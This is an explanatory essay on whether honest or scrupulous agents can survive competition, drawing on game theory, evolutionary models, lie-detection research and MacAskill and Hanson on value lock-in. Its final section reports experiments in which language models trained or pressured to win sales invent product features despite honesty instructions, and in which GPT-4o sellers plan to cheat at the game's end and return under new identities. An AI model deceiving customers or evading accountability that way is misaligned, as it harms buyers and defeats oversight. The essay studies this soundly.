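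A group can wait until the race is over to create happy people, but a ban on building its ships with suffering labour has to apply during the race, when the ships are built. Buhler's humane group weighs suffering against happiness and will accept some suffering, so it does not hold a side constraint in Nozick's sense. An absolute ban would apply at the same moments, with no limit on how much it could slow the group's growth. Many moral outlooks include both a wish to create good lives and a refusal to use certain means, so there is no single answer to whether "good values" can compete.

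Shulman's strategy also works only for goals that can wait. It does nothing to make people alive today happier, and someone who cares about their happiness can't put it off for a billion years.

Buhler says he is deeply uncertain how strong the curse is. One reader saw no evidence that any single selection pressure would dominate the long-run future, and noted that evolution produces very different results even under strong, uniform pressure. Another replied that nearly all animal species, however different, are selfish or care only for close relatives, so a single trait like unconcern for suffering is easier to predict than a whole set of values.

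A reader of Buhler's preceding post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, objected that if ships can easily travel at nearly the speed of light, eager settlers and reluctant ones will move at almost the same pace. Another reader asked how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. If there are many, a group that refuses to create suffering minds can take one that doesn't require them. If the only route requires such minds, the group will never get there, and others will dominate it. Nobody yet knows how much slower the best morally permitted route would be for such an advanced civilisation.

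### Can shares become fixed?

All these formulas assume that competition continues. MacAskill argues that it might stop, perhaps within the lifetimes of people now alive. A group's share can fall through slower growth, seizure by rivals, or members abandoning their values, and each of these could end.

Growth differences stop mattering once groups have claimed everything within reach. Groups would also stop seizing territory from each other if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, a condition called defence dominance in international relations. MacAskill thinks defence dominance might last indefinitely after widespread space settlement. He also expects groups to be able to avoid abandoning their values. People might live as long as they liked or design successors with values of their choosing. A state could have an advanced AI enforce its constitution, store copies of the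 AI in several places, and occasionally restart the original to check whether later versions had changed.

A freeze would protect slow-growing values from further losses but make earlier losses permanent. With a handicap of 1 percentage point, a group that starts with half of everything would hold about 38 percent if shares froze after 50 years, and less than 1 percent if they froze after 500. The first allocation of star systems would therefore matter a great deal. MacAskill notes that "finders keepers" would favour whoever is most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Davidson adds that a leading country would ordinarily lose its advantage when technology stops improving and the others catch up, but it could keep the lead if it claimed the solar system while it was ahead.

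MacAskill thinks the freeze could begin before any of these technologies is complete. Leaders who secure ten years in power might use them to secure another twenty, and then forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He is not confident that such events will happen, but he expects this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be.

Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He wrote that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software can be copied forever but still decays as the things around it change. Immortality also does not let anyone take over the world, since immortal beings could go on competing. Hanson thought that only a sudden leap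 by a single AI system might allow a permanent takeover, which he doubted would happen. He added that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

MacAskill's 2025 paper partly meets these objections. Checking an AI against its stored original is meant to prevent the drift that Hanson sees in firms and software, though nobody has tried it on the scale required. Defence dominance also doesn't require a world ruler, and in Hanson's own frontier model, settled oases are easier to defend than to take. MacAskill and Hanson disagree more about whether the inhabitants' values would stay the same behind those defences. MacAskill's book proposed limiting competition between values for long enough to work out which are best. Hanson warned against this, guessing that a central power strong enough to do it would make values converge much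 faster than competition would.

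## Can a reputation for scruples repay what they cost?

So far the honest grain merchant has only lost money by his rule. But buyers talk to each other, and if they learn that he never lies about damp grain, they may pay him more than his rival or stop dealing with the rival altogether. He could then recover the 2 in every 100 that honesty costs him. Whether he does depends on what buyers can find out about him before they deal with him.

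### Giving up an option

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a kidnapper who loses his nerve. He would like to let his victim go, but she could then identify him to the police. She promises not to. Both know that once she is free she will have no reason to keep the promise, so he may kill her, although both would prefer her release. Schelling suggests that she confess a crime of her own, or commit one in front of him, so that he could expose her if she talked. Making it worse for herself to talk helps her, because it gives him a reason to believe her promise.

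An article in Prospect points out that few kidnap victims have anything bad enough to confess. But a victim wouldn't need a confession if her kidnapper could see that she never breaks her word.

Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021) work through a similar problem with money in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*. A trustor has 3 euros and can keep them or hand them to a trustee. If she hands them over, the sum doubles to 6, and the trustee decides how much to return. A trustee who cares only about money would return nothing, so the trustor keeps her 3 euros and the trustee gets nothing. But if the trustor knows that the trustee would feel bound to return 4, she hands the money over and ends up with 4, while the trustee ends up with 2. The trustee loses money by returning the 4 euros, but she is 2 euros better off overall because the trustor knew she would return them.

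The same mechanism can reward unpleasant traits. Suppose one player proposes how to split 4 euros, and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. A responder who accepts any positive amount will get 1 euro at most, while one with a reputation for angrily rejecting anything below 2 will get 2. Akdeniz and Van Veelen therefore expect commitment to produce vengefulness as well as honesty.

A partner may also care how firmly somebody holds a rule. Suppose each deal earns a merchant 5 and his partner 3, but in one deal out of ten the merchant could make an extra 20 through a fraud that leaves the partner 50 worse off than if they had never dealt. A merchant who decides case by case will commit the fraud when the chance comes. His partner would lose 2.3 per deal on average, so he stays away. He will deal with a merchant who never commits fraud, and that merchant earns 5 on every deal.

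A merchant who puts a weight of 30 on a lie would be just as safe to deal with as one who has an absolute rule against lying, because the fraud is worth only 20 to him. But his partners would have to know both the weight and how much he could gain by lying, whereas with an absolute rule they only have to know that he keeps it.

### Conscience as a signal

The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, proposed that feelings can serve the same purpose as the victim's confession. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody could catch him. Others can trust him only if they can tell that he is like this, and his word doesn't prove it, since a cheat would say the same. Frank relied on signs that people don't fully control, such as blushing. Blushing may embarrass a liar, but people who need someone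 to trust may seek out a person who blushes easily.

In Frank's model, people meet once in pairs to run a joint venture, and nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野 2021), a Japanese review of the model, works through an example with payoffs in the ratio 1:2:3:4. Two honest partners get 3 each, and two cheats get 2 each. When a cheat meets an honest partner, the cheat gets 4 and the partner gets 1. Any pair can instead choose a limited venture, where they can watch each other and both get 2.

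An honest person who thinks that her partner is honest with probability *p* expects 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from the full venture, which is more than 2 when *p* is above one half. She judges *p* from how her partner looks and from how common honesty is. Cheats imitate the signs of honesty, but imperfectly. 鵜野 calculates that someone who looks like a typical honest person has an 81 percent chance of being honest in a population where 70 percent are honest, but only a 44 percent chance where 30 percent are. Everyone wants a partner who looks trustworthy, so people end up with partners who look about as trustworthy as they do.

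In a simplified version with invented proportions, a quarter of honest people have an open face that no cheat can copy, a quarter of cheats have a shifty face that no honest person has, and everyone else looks ordinary. An ordinary-looking person is then as likely to be honest as someone picked at random from the population.

If fewer than half the population are honest, nobody trusts an ordinary face. Honest people with open faces pair up and get 3 each, while other honest people get 2, so honest people average 2.25. Cheats get 2, so honesty spreads. If 60 percent are honest, people start to trust ordinary faces, and the cheats who have them benefit. Honest people now average 2.4 and cheats 2.9, so honesty declines. The population settles at about half honest.

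Frank's book *Passions within Reason* (1988) adds the effort of telling cheats from honest people. Suppose anyone can do this by looking closely, which lowers their payoff by 0.5 in the units above. An honest person who looks closely always finds an honest partner and gets 2.5. One who trusts blindly gets 1 + 2*h* on average, where *h* is the honest share of the population. When *h* is above 75 percent, blind trust is better, so nobody checks and cheats do better than honest people. Below 75 percent, honest people check, the cheats are left with each other and get 2, and honesty spreads. The honest share therefore settles at 75 percent. If looking closely lowered the payoff by only 0.25, it would settle at 87.5 percent.

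In this model, honest people therefore lose nothing overall by having a conscience, because they earn as much as cheats once the mix of the two types settles. But cheating never disappears, since honest people stop checking for cheats when cheats are rare.

Frank's argument requires that the signs of a conscience are hard to fake. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts this, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may be uncommon because people find them out, in which case their record matters more than how they look. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants were more likely to choose partners who intended to cheat than partners who intended to cooperate, when no institution steered them towards cooperators. The intending cheats were better at manipulating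 their potential victims than the victims were at reading them.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) raises the theoretical objection that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. On that view, a visible conscience helps people who already want to cooperate find each other, but does not make cooperation worthwhile for those who would rather cheat.

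### Records instead of faces

People can also judge others by their record and help those who have treated others well, which is called indirect reciprocity. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund calculated that it can last only if the chance of knowing a partner's record is greater than what the helper gives up divided by what the recipient gains.

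Suppose that helping someone means giving up 2 units so that the other person gains 10. Most people help everyone except those they know have refused others. Such a person receives 10 and gives up 2 in each round, for a gain of 8. Someone who never helps gives up nothing, but a partner who knows his record refuses him. If *q* is the chance that a partner knows it, he receives 10(1 − *q*) on average. He does worse than the helpers if this is less than 8, so *q* has to be above 0.2. If one partner in ten knows his record, he gets 9 and his type spreads, but if three in ten know it, he gets 7 and his type dies out.

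For the grain merchant, this condition is hard to meet. By lying about a damp cargo he would gain 20, and the buyer would lose 20. Honesty costs him as much as it benefits the buyer, so he would not come out ahead even if others were certain to know his record. If the damp grain also ruined the rest of the buyer's store, bringing the buyer's loss to 80, the chance that others know his record would need to exceed only one quarter. Reputation can therefore more easily make up for what an agent loses through scruples when the acts he refuses would harm others much more than they would benefit him.

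Records also have to be accurate, and observers have to agree about them. Suppose Anna thinks Carl is a good man and Ben thinks he is a cheat. When Dora refuses to help Carl, Ben approves, but Anna thinks worse of her. Anna and Ben now disagree about Dora too, which may affect what they think of anyone who helps her.

Earlier researchers had identified eight norms for judging others that keep cooperation stable when everyone shares the same information. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information* (2018), Christian Hilbe and colleagues let individuals form private opinions and sometimes misperceive what others did. Most of the eight norms then stopped being stable. Even when one did evolve, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common.

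*Quantitative Assessment Can Stabilize Indirect Reciprocity Under Imperfect Information* (2023), by Laura Schmid and colleagues, describes a partial remedy. In their model, individuals give each other scores instead of simply labeling each other good or bad, and cooperate with anyone whose score is above a threshold. A single mistake then rarely changes how others treat someone, so errors tend to correct themselves. Four norms were robust under imperfect information.

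Private judgement is a particular problem for people whose scruples consist of refusals, because observers can interpret the same refusal differently. A state that won't join an ally's attack, for example, may seem principled to one neighbour and disloyal to another.

### Being chosen

People can respond to a bad partner by finding a better one instead of refusing to help. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber base their account of fairness on partner choice in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013). They argue that humans evolved while competing to be chosen for joint ventures such as hunting.

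Suppose two equally skilled hunters can catch game worth 100 together. Either could find another partner who would split the catch evenly, but the search would reduce his share by 5. If one offers the other less than 45, the other leaves. If he offers 70, he keeps his partner but gives away 25 more than he needs to. Competition for partners therefore pushes offers towards an even split. If the search reduced a hunter's share by 40 instead, an offer of just over 10 would keep the partner. Scruples about fairness are most advantageous where it is easy to change partners.

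Baumard and colleagues think that choosing partners by reputation selects for people who care about fairness rather than pretend to. Pretenders constantly have to work out whether anyone is watching, and when they get it wrong, others avoid them. Being fair may therefore be the easiest and safest way to look fair.

But partner choice rewards whatever traits partners want. As Akdeniz and Van Veelen note, someone proposing how to split money would rather deal with a person who accepts bad offers. A smuggler looks for an accomplice who will lie to customs officers. A scruple that protects third parties may therefore drive partners away.

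### Which preferences survive

Most of the examples so far have compared a few types of people whose characters were fixed in advance. Economists have also asked what happens when almost any preferences can arise. In this approach, people act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. For example, someone may enjoy generosity, but this preference spreads only if it makes its holders richer or gives them more descendants.

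The answer depends heavily on whether people can see each other's preferences. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya show that when preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of behaving would give everyone more. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that nobody could earn more by being the only one to act differently. So in a prisoner's dilemma, a population of cheats can't be stable if preferences are visible, and a population of cooperators can't be stable if they are hidden.

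The argument about visible preferences uses what theorists call a secret handshake. Suppose everyone cheats, and a few newcomers arrive who cheat everyone except each other. They lose nothing when they meet the majority and gain when they meet each other, so they spread. But they succeed because they cheat outsiders. Someone with a side constraint against cheating would also deal honestly with the cheats, and lose by it.

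Visible preferences can also favour spite when only some kinds of preference can arise. An example in Alger's *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (2022) fits two people fishing in the same lake, where one person's effort lowers the other's return. If both care only about their own catch, each puts in 4 units of effort and earns 16. If one of them visibly enjoys the other's losses half as much as his own gains, he fishes harder, at about 4.5 units, and the other cuts back to about 3.9 because the lake is emptier. The spiteful fisher then earns about 16.02 and the other about 15. Spite therefore spreads at first, although two spiteful fishers earn only 14.8 each.

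Visible altruism spreads for the same reason where one person's effort raises the return to the other's, as Alger suggests it does in whale hunting. In her model, *k* measures this effect, and is negative where one person's effort lowers the other's return. The stable weight on the other's payoff is *k*/(2 − *k*), which is one third when *k* is one half, and minus one fifth in the lake, where *k* is minus one half.

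This result assumes that people always respond to what others want. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton add agents who commit to a fixed action whatever others want, and altruism and spite are then no longer the only stable outcomes. If complexity is also penalized, a simple fixed action wins in a single game, and the secret handshake fails because it is too complicated. But across many different games, having a separate rule for each is complicated too, and in their simulations general altruism or spite can then return. Their model contains no moral rules, but a rule like "never lie" is very simple.

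When preferences are hidden, moral behaviour can still survive if people tend to meet their own type. Assortment, usually written *r*, is the chance that a rare type meets its own kind. It is zero in a large population that mixes at random and one half between full siblings. Living in small groups or choosing similar partners also raises it.

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found the preferences that are stable under these conditions in *Homo Moralis* (2013). Their agent, which they named after the title, has the preference function

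*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) *w*(*x*, *y*) + κ *w*(*x*, *x*).

Here *w*(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from doing *x* when the partner does *y*, and κ is the agent's degree of morality, between 0 and 1. The first term is the agent's actual payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does, which resembles Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted this way. An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, and one with κ = 1 cares only about Kant's test. Alger and Weibull proved that, under fairly general conditions, the stable κ equals the degree of assortment, *r*.

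In a donation game, each player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*. Helping lowers the agent's actual payoff by *c*, whatever the partner does. It raises the payoff in the Kantian test from 0 to *b* − *c*. The total gain from helping is therefore

(1 − κ)(−*c*) + κ(*b* − *c*) = κ*b* − *c*.

Since κ = *r*, the agent helps if *rb* is greater than *c*. If helping costs 2 and gives a benefit of 10, the agent helps when *r* is above 0.2. Indirect reciprocity has the same threshold, with the chance of knowing a partner's record in place of *r*.

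An agent who helps as an absolute rule earns *rb* − *c* per meeting on average when her type is rare and nobody else helps, while the others earn nothing. With *r* = 0.3 she gains 1 and her type spreads, but with *r* = 0.1 she loses 1. Homo moralis avoids this loss because it stops helping when helping no longer benefits its type, so it has no side constraint in Nozick's sense.

Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, find that morality becomes stronger and more selective when agents can see each other's type and adjust their own morality accordingly. Such agents evolve to be fully Kantian towards their own type, but towards others they have only the degree of morality that would be stable if people met at random.

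### Do people trust those who refuse?

Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett ran five studies for *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016) to test whether people prefer partners who keep absolute rules. Participants learned how other people had judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man to his death to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants rated those who opposed pushing him as more moral and more trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them with more money in economic games.

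Everett and other colleagues later asked people in 22 countries about dilemmas from the pandemic, in *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis* (2021). Participants put less trust in leaders who would harm some people to save others, but more trust in leaders who wanted to help impartially, wherever help would do the most good. People may therefore distrust a willingness to use others as a means more than they distrust a concern for consequences in general.

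Dries Bostyn, Subramanya Chandrashekar and Arne Roets found a limit to the effect in *Deontologists Are Not Always Trusted Over Utilitarians* (2023). They varied features of the dilemmas, such as whether the harm was deadly and whether it came from an action or a failure to act. These features made some difference to whom participants trusted, but participants' own views mattered much more. They favoured people who shared their view on whether to accept the sacrifice.

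On this evidence, a reputation for refusing harmful trade-offs is most valuable among people who would refuse them too. A scrupulous minority surrounded by people who approve of such trade-offs might gain nothing from its reputation, or even be penalized for it. But when both sides prefer their own kind, they raise the degree of assortment, which allows hidden morality to survive in Alger and Weibull's theory. These experiments mostly measured reactions to opinions about imaginary cases. Seeing someone give up real money for a rule is much better evidence that they will keep it.

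### Where reputation fails

Reputation can't repay a scruple that nobody observes. If grain from twenty boats goes into one warehouse, buyers never learn whose cargo was damp, and *q* is zero. An honest merchant who met his buyers in person could still gain if they could see his honesty in his face, but a company or a state would have to open its books or admit inspectors to show its honesty, and some rivals would then learn its secrets.

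A reputation is also worthless if cheats can easily copy it. In the example with the three kinds of face, if a quarter of cheats learn to look open and the rest look ordinary, nobody can use faces to identify cheats. When honest people make up less than half the population, they get 2, the same as cheats, so honesty has no tendency to spread. When they make up more than half, cheats do better. Even a few good imitators reduce the value of an honest face.

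Final encounters are another problem. Take the merchant who earns 5 per deal and can make an extra 20 by fraud. If he cares only about his reputation, and a fraud would end his trade, he will stay honest while he expects more than four further deals and cheat once he expects fewer. A partner who sees the end coming will avoid the last few deals, which gives the merchant a reason to cheat earlier. A merchant with a real scruple would stay honest to the end. But if partners can't tell him from the other merchant, they will avoid him as well. If they trust him, he gives up the 20 and has no future trade to earn it back.

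The last deal may also be by far the largest. Akdeniz and Van Veelen point out that serious chances to help or betray someone may be very rare, so everyday dealings provide little protection when one comes. A race to claim all the unclaimed resources within reach is an extreme case, because the winner may never need anyone's trust again.

Finally, a reputation matters only to someone who needs partners. In the game with the 3 euros, the trustee needs the trustor to hand over the money. If the trustee were strong enough to take it, his reputation would not matter. Even a rival that doesn't use force suffers less from being avoided if it is large. Suppose that trade adds 4 percentage points to a country's growth, multiplied by the fraction of the world economy with which it trades, and that an unscrupulous country gains 2 points from its methods. If everyone else refuses to trade with it, a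 country with 10 percent of the world economy loses 3.6 points, more than it gains. A country with half of the world economy loses 2 points and breaks even. A country with 80 percent loses only 0.8 points, while each of the countries that refuse to trade with it loses 3.2.

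## Do honest agents lose to deceivers?

Honest agents can benefit from their reputation only if people find out who lied, and a successful liar prevents that. How much an honest agent loses to such a liar depends partly on how strict its honesty is.

### Lying and keeping quiet

A ban on lying lets an agent stay silent about bad news, while a duty to disclose requires the agent to volunteer it. The grain merchant gets 86 for a damp cargo if he declares it and 106 if he calls it sound. If he were only forbidden to lie, he could say nothing. One cargo in ten is damp, so a cargo of unknown condition is worth 0.9 × 106 + 0.1 × 86 = 104 on average. If buyers pay that much, he loses 2 on each damp cargo instead of 20, and his average loss across all cargoes falls from 2 to 0.2.

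This works only until buyers notice that he praises his sound cargoes and says nothing about the damp ones. They then treat his silence as an admission that the cargo is damp, and offer 86. He could keep quiet about every cargo and get 104 each time, but he would earn the same average by declaring the damp ones. So when buyers are attentive, a ban on lying costs as much as a duty to disclose, and it costs less only when silence misleads people.

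### How liars use up trust

Suppose a receiver gains 2 by acting on a true message and loses 3 by acting on a false one. If a fraction *p* of messages are true, acting on them earns the receiver 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* is above 60 percent. An honest sender earns 1 when a receiver acts on the message, and a liar earns 2. Neither earns anything if the receiver ignores the message.

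When 5 percent of senders are liars, receivers trust everyone because doing so gains them an average of 1.75 per message. Liars then earn twice as much as honest senders. If the extra profit lets liars grow 10 percentage points a year faster, their share rises from 5 to 40 percent in about 25 years. Above 40 percent, receivers lose on average by trusting, so they stop.

Biologists call this kind of pattern frequency dependence, because a strategy's success depends on how common it is. Lying is very profitable while it is rare but earns nothing once it is common. Honest senders don't recover when trust collapses, though, because receivers who can't tell the two types apart ignore both. If one receiver in ten still trusts senders, liars earn 0.2 on average and honest senders 0.1, so the liars' share still grows.

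Honest senders recover if they can prove their honesty. Suppose letting receivers inspect the goods lowers an honest sender's payoff by 0.25. Honest senders then earn 0.75, while liars, who can't pass an inspection, earn nothing. Even afterwards, receivers have no reason to start trusting messages without proof, since those almost certainly come from liars. Honest senders still earn 0.25 less than they would without liars, but their share no longer falls.

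### Evolutionary models of lying

*The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) simulates populations in which individuals copy others who do better. A sender rolls a die and reports the number, truthfully or not. A receiver either believes the report or picks one of the other five numbers. If the receiver chooses the wrong number, the sender gets *s* and the receiver gets *r*. For "black lies", *s* is positive and *r* is negative, so the sender profits from the receiver's mistake.

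If a fraction *y* of receivers believe what they hear, a liar earns *s*(*y* + 0.8(1 − *y*)) on average, because a receiver who disbelieves a lie still guesses wrong four times in five. A truthful sender earns *s*(1 − *y*). Senders therefore do better by lying whenever more than a sixth of receivers believe them, and receivers do better by believing as long as fewer than five sixths of senders lie. Neither side gains by switching when five sixths of senders lie and five sixths of receivers disbelieve them. The simulations settled at other values, which depended on the payoffs, but most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved them. When the lies harmed both sides, everyone soon told the truth and believed it.

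Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, replaced the die with a coin and made some individuals permanent senders and others permanent receivers. If *x* is the share of liars and *y* the share of believers, then apart from constants that set the speed,

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*y* − 1) and d*y*/d*t* = −*y*(1 − *y*)(2*x* − 1).

Suppose 60 percent of senders lie and 60 percent of receivers believe them. Lying spreads because most receivers believe, and belief declines because most senders lie. Once fewer than half of receivers believe, lying declines too, until most senders are truthful and belief returns. In an infinite population this cycle never ends. In a finite population, chance eventually leaves all senders with one strategy and all receivers with one, for example a population of liars facing a population of believers. The side with less at stake is more likely to win,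 because it changes more slowly and can exploit the other once the other has settled on a strategy. The same game can describe the viceroy butterfly, which looks like the poisonous monarch, and the blue jays that decide whether to eat it.

In these models a sender gains only when the receiver gets the answer wrong, so telling the truth to receivers who will disbelieve it is another way of deceiving them. No honest trade benefits both sides, and receivers can't check a sender's record or refuse to deal. The models explain why lying leads to disbelief, but they don't include an agent like the honest merchant, who wants buyers to believe him.

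They do show that it matters who meets whom. *Lying on networks* (2020), by the same three researchers as the 2019 model, placed the game on networks where people mostly deal with neighbours but have a few distant contacts. Black lies spread less there than in a randomly mixing population, but only when the sender gained less than the receiver lost. A lie about damp grain falls just outside that range, because the seller gains exactly what the buyer loses.

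### How much people lie, and how well others notice

Real people are more honest than the individuals in these models. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private and receives money according to the number he reports. Researchers cannot tell whether a given person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

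On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the experiment paid 1 euro per point, honest participants would average 3.50 euros and determined liars 6 euros. Giving up three quarters of the difference leaves an average of about 4.10 euros. The result held when the stakes were 500 times larger. In further experiments, Abeler and colleagues found that people mainly wanted to be honest and to be seen as honest.

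These participants had no rivals, though, and only the experimenter lost money. An average also doesn't show what would happen in a market, where the least scrupulous can expand. If three senders in four told the truth, receivers in the example above would trust every message, and the quarter who lied would earn twice as much as the honest senders.

Receivers could limit the damage if they were good at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths.

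If receivers in the example judge messages this well and act only on those that seem true, they act on 61 percent of true messages and 53 percent of false ones. Trusting then becomes worthwhile when about 57 percent of senders are honest, instead of 60 percent. Liars still do better, earning an average of 1.06 per message while honest senders earn 0.61. Honest senders would have to be believed twice as often as liars to earn as much. These results are a problem for Frank's theory that a visible conscience helps honest people find each other.

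Hiring experts to detect lies would not help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Bond and DePaulo later found that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. They also found that the best individual scores, about 75 percent, were no higher than guessing would sometimes produce.

In such experiments, usually half the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the effects of that proportion. People tend to believe what they hear, so they are right more often when most statements are true. If nine statements in ten were true and judges recognised truths and lies at the same rates as in the experiments, they would be right about 60 percent of the time but would still miss more than half the lies. The experiments also leave out what buyers usually rely on, such as opening a sack, asking a previous customer or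 coming back to complain.

### Language models that compete for customers

Since 2025, researchers have studied deception under competition by having language models sell things. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Twenty audience members, simulated by another language model, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning version. In one variant, shown in the table, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. The trained model then competed with its untrained self, and a separate language model checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

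| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou describe the Llama sales result as a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, which is about 3 more misleading pitches in every 1,000. The win rate rose by about 59 contests in 1,000, so the misrepresentation that the checker caught can't explain most of the extra wins. The rise in misleading pitches is also doubtful, because in two of the three runs the checker flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training.

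Other results are stronger. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation nearly tripled, and this result held in all three checks. With a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories, the share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.4 to 3.6 percent. But disinformation in elections did not rise on average with that audience, and on social media Llama won more often while spreading less disinformation. Training a model to win can therefore make it more deceptive, but the experiment doesn't show that models win because they deceive.

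People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Neither these people nor the simulated audience could examine the product, return it or remember the seller. El and Zou note that real users might penalise invented claims and that some pitches could be illegal under American consumer law.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false listing beats an honest one. Four language models acting as buyers chose between two listings for the same product, one of which had invented features added. The most sceptical buyer chose the padded listing 80 percent of the time when it contained one invented feature, and at least 90 percent of the time when it contained several. The other three almost always chose it. An honest seller would get at most one sale in five from such buyers against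 a rival who padded the listing for an identical product.

The same four models also worked as sellers, using real product catalogues. Even when they were instructed to be honest, between 63 and 80 percent of the features they added under competitive pressure were not supported by the product's record. Rewording the instruction did not reliably help. Sellers with a distinctive product invented very little, but the rate of invention rose sharply when many sellers offered the same goods. The grain trade is one such market, since one merchant's sound wheat is much like another's.

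Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added repeat dealing and public ratings in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. Buyers and sellers were all copies of the language model GPT-4o. A seller earned 4 for a good product described honestly, 1 for a poor one described honestly, and 6 for a poor one passed off as good, which lost the buyer 4. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When asked about their plans, all the sellers showed an intention to cheat at the end of the game, when ratings would no longer matter, and 63 percent showed an intention to return under a new identity. Human sellers do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 percent before sellers left the site.

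About 13 percent of sales in this market were fakes. There were far fewer in versions where sellers could talk to each other and came under financial pressure. The platform also fixed the prices, so an honest seller could not undercut a dishonest one. Each seller's budget went back to the same level at the start of every round, so a successful cheat could not use its profits to expand. The simulation therefore shows which behaviour earns more, but not which sellers would take over a market.

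All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Audits, stakes and proof

In the example with the receivers, a liar earns 2 and an honest sender earns 1. Suppose that an auditor catches a lie with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*, but also wrongly fines a truthful sender with probability *e*. Honesty is more profitable when

1 − *eF* > 2 − *qF*, or (*q* − *e*)*F* > 1.

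If the auditor catches 30 percent of lies and wrongly fines 5 percent of truthful senders, any fine above 4 makes honesty more profitable than lying. With a fine of 5, honest senders earn 0.75 and liars 0.50. But if the auditor catches only 10 percent of lies, the fine has to exceed 20, and honest senders then lose money too. No fine can make honesty both profitable and the better choice unless lies are fined at more than twice the rate of true statements.

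Yang and colleagues faced this problem when designing penalties for a platform that sees complaints but never learns which ones are justified. Because some satisfied customers complain by mistake, a heavy penalty proportional to all complaints cost honest sellers 9 percent of their sales. The researchers' own rule ignores complaints up to slightly above the level honest sellers normally receive. It penalises the excess more severely when the seller has a high rating, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. Under this rule, honest sellers lost nothing to mistaken complaints. The rule fails when dishonest sellers receive hardly more complaints than honest ones.

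The penalty reduced the liars' sales, but by itself it barely changed how much the models lied. They lied much less only when the software also reminded them to reconsider what they had just done when their rating fell. With a lasting reminder, the two worst offenders ended with fabrication rates of 16 and 20 percent. If sellers don't learn this way, a penalty has to work by shrinking the liars' market share. Yang and colleagues did not test sellers who collude or who move to another platform.

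Fines are also useless against a liar who has already spent the money or disappeared. Lei and colleagues tested a remedy in which a seller can stake 8 on a claim. A buyer who suspects a lie can pay 1 to challenge it, and wins the stake if the claim was false. A seller who stakes money on a lie earns 6 if nobody challenges it and loses 2 if somebody does. An honest sale of a good product earns 4, so lying earns less on average whenever buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. A cheated buyer has good reason to challenge, because winning turns a loss of 4 into a gain of 3.

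With stakes available, fakes fell from about 13 percent of sales to 3 percent. Sellers' total profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. The quality of goods did not fall near the end of the game, since a stake is as much at risk in the last round as in the first. Stakes helped much less when the researchers told sellers they were in a price war. Lei and colleagues also assumed that every challenge reveals the truth, which is the hardest thing to arrange in a real market.

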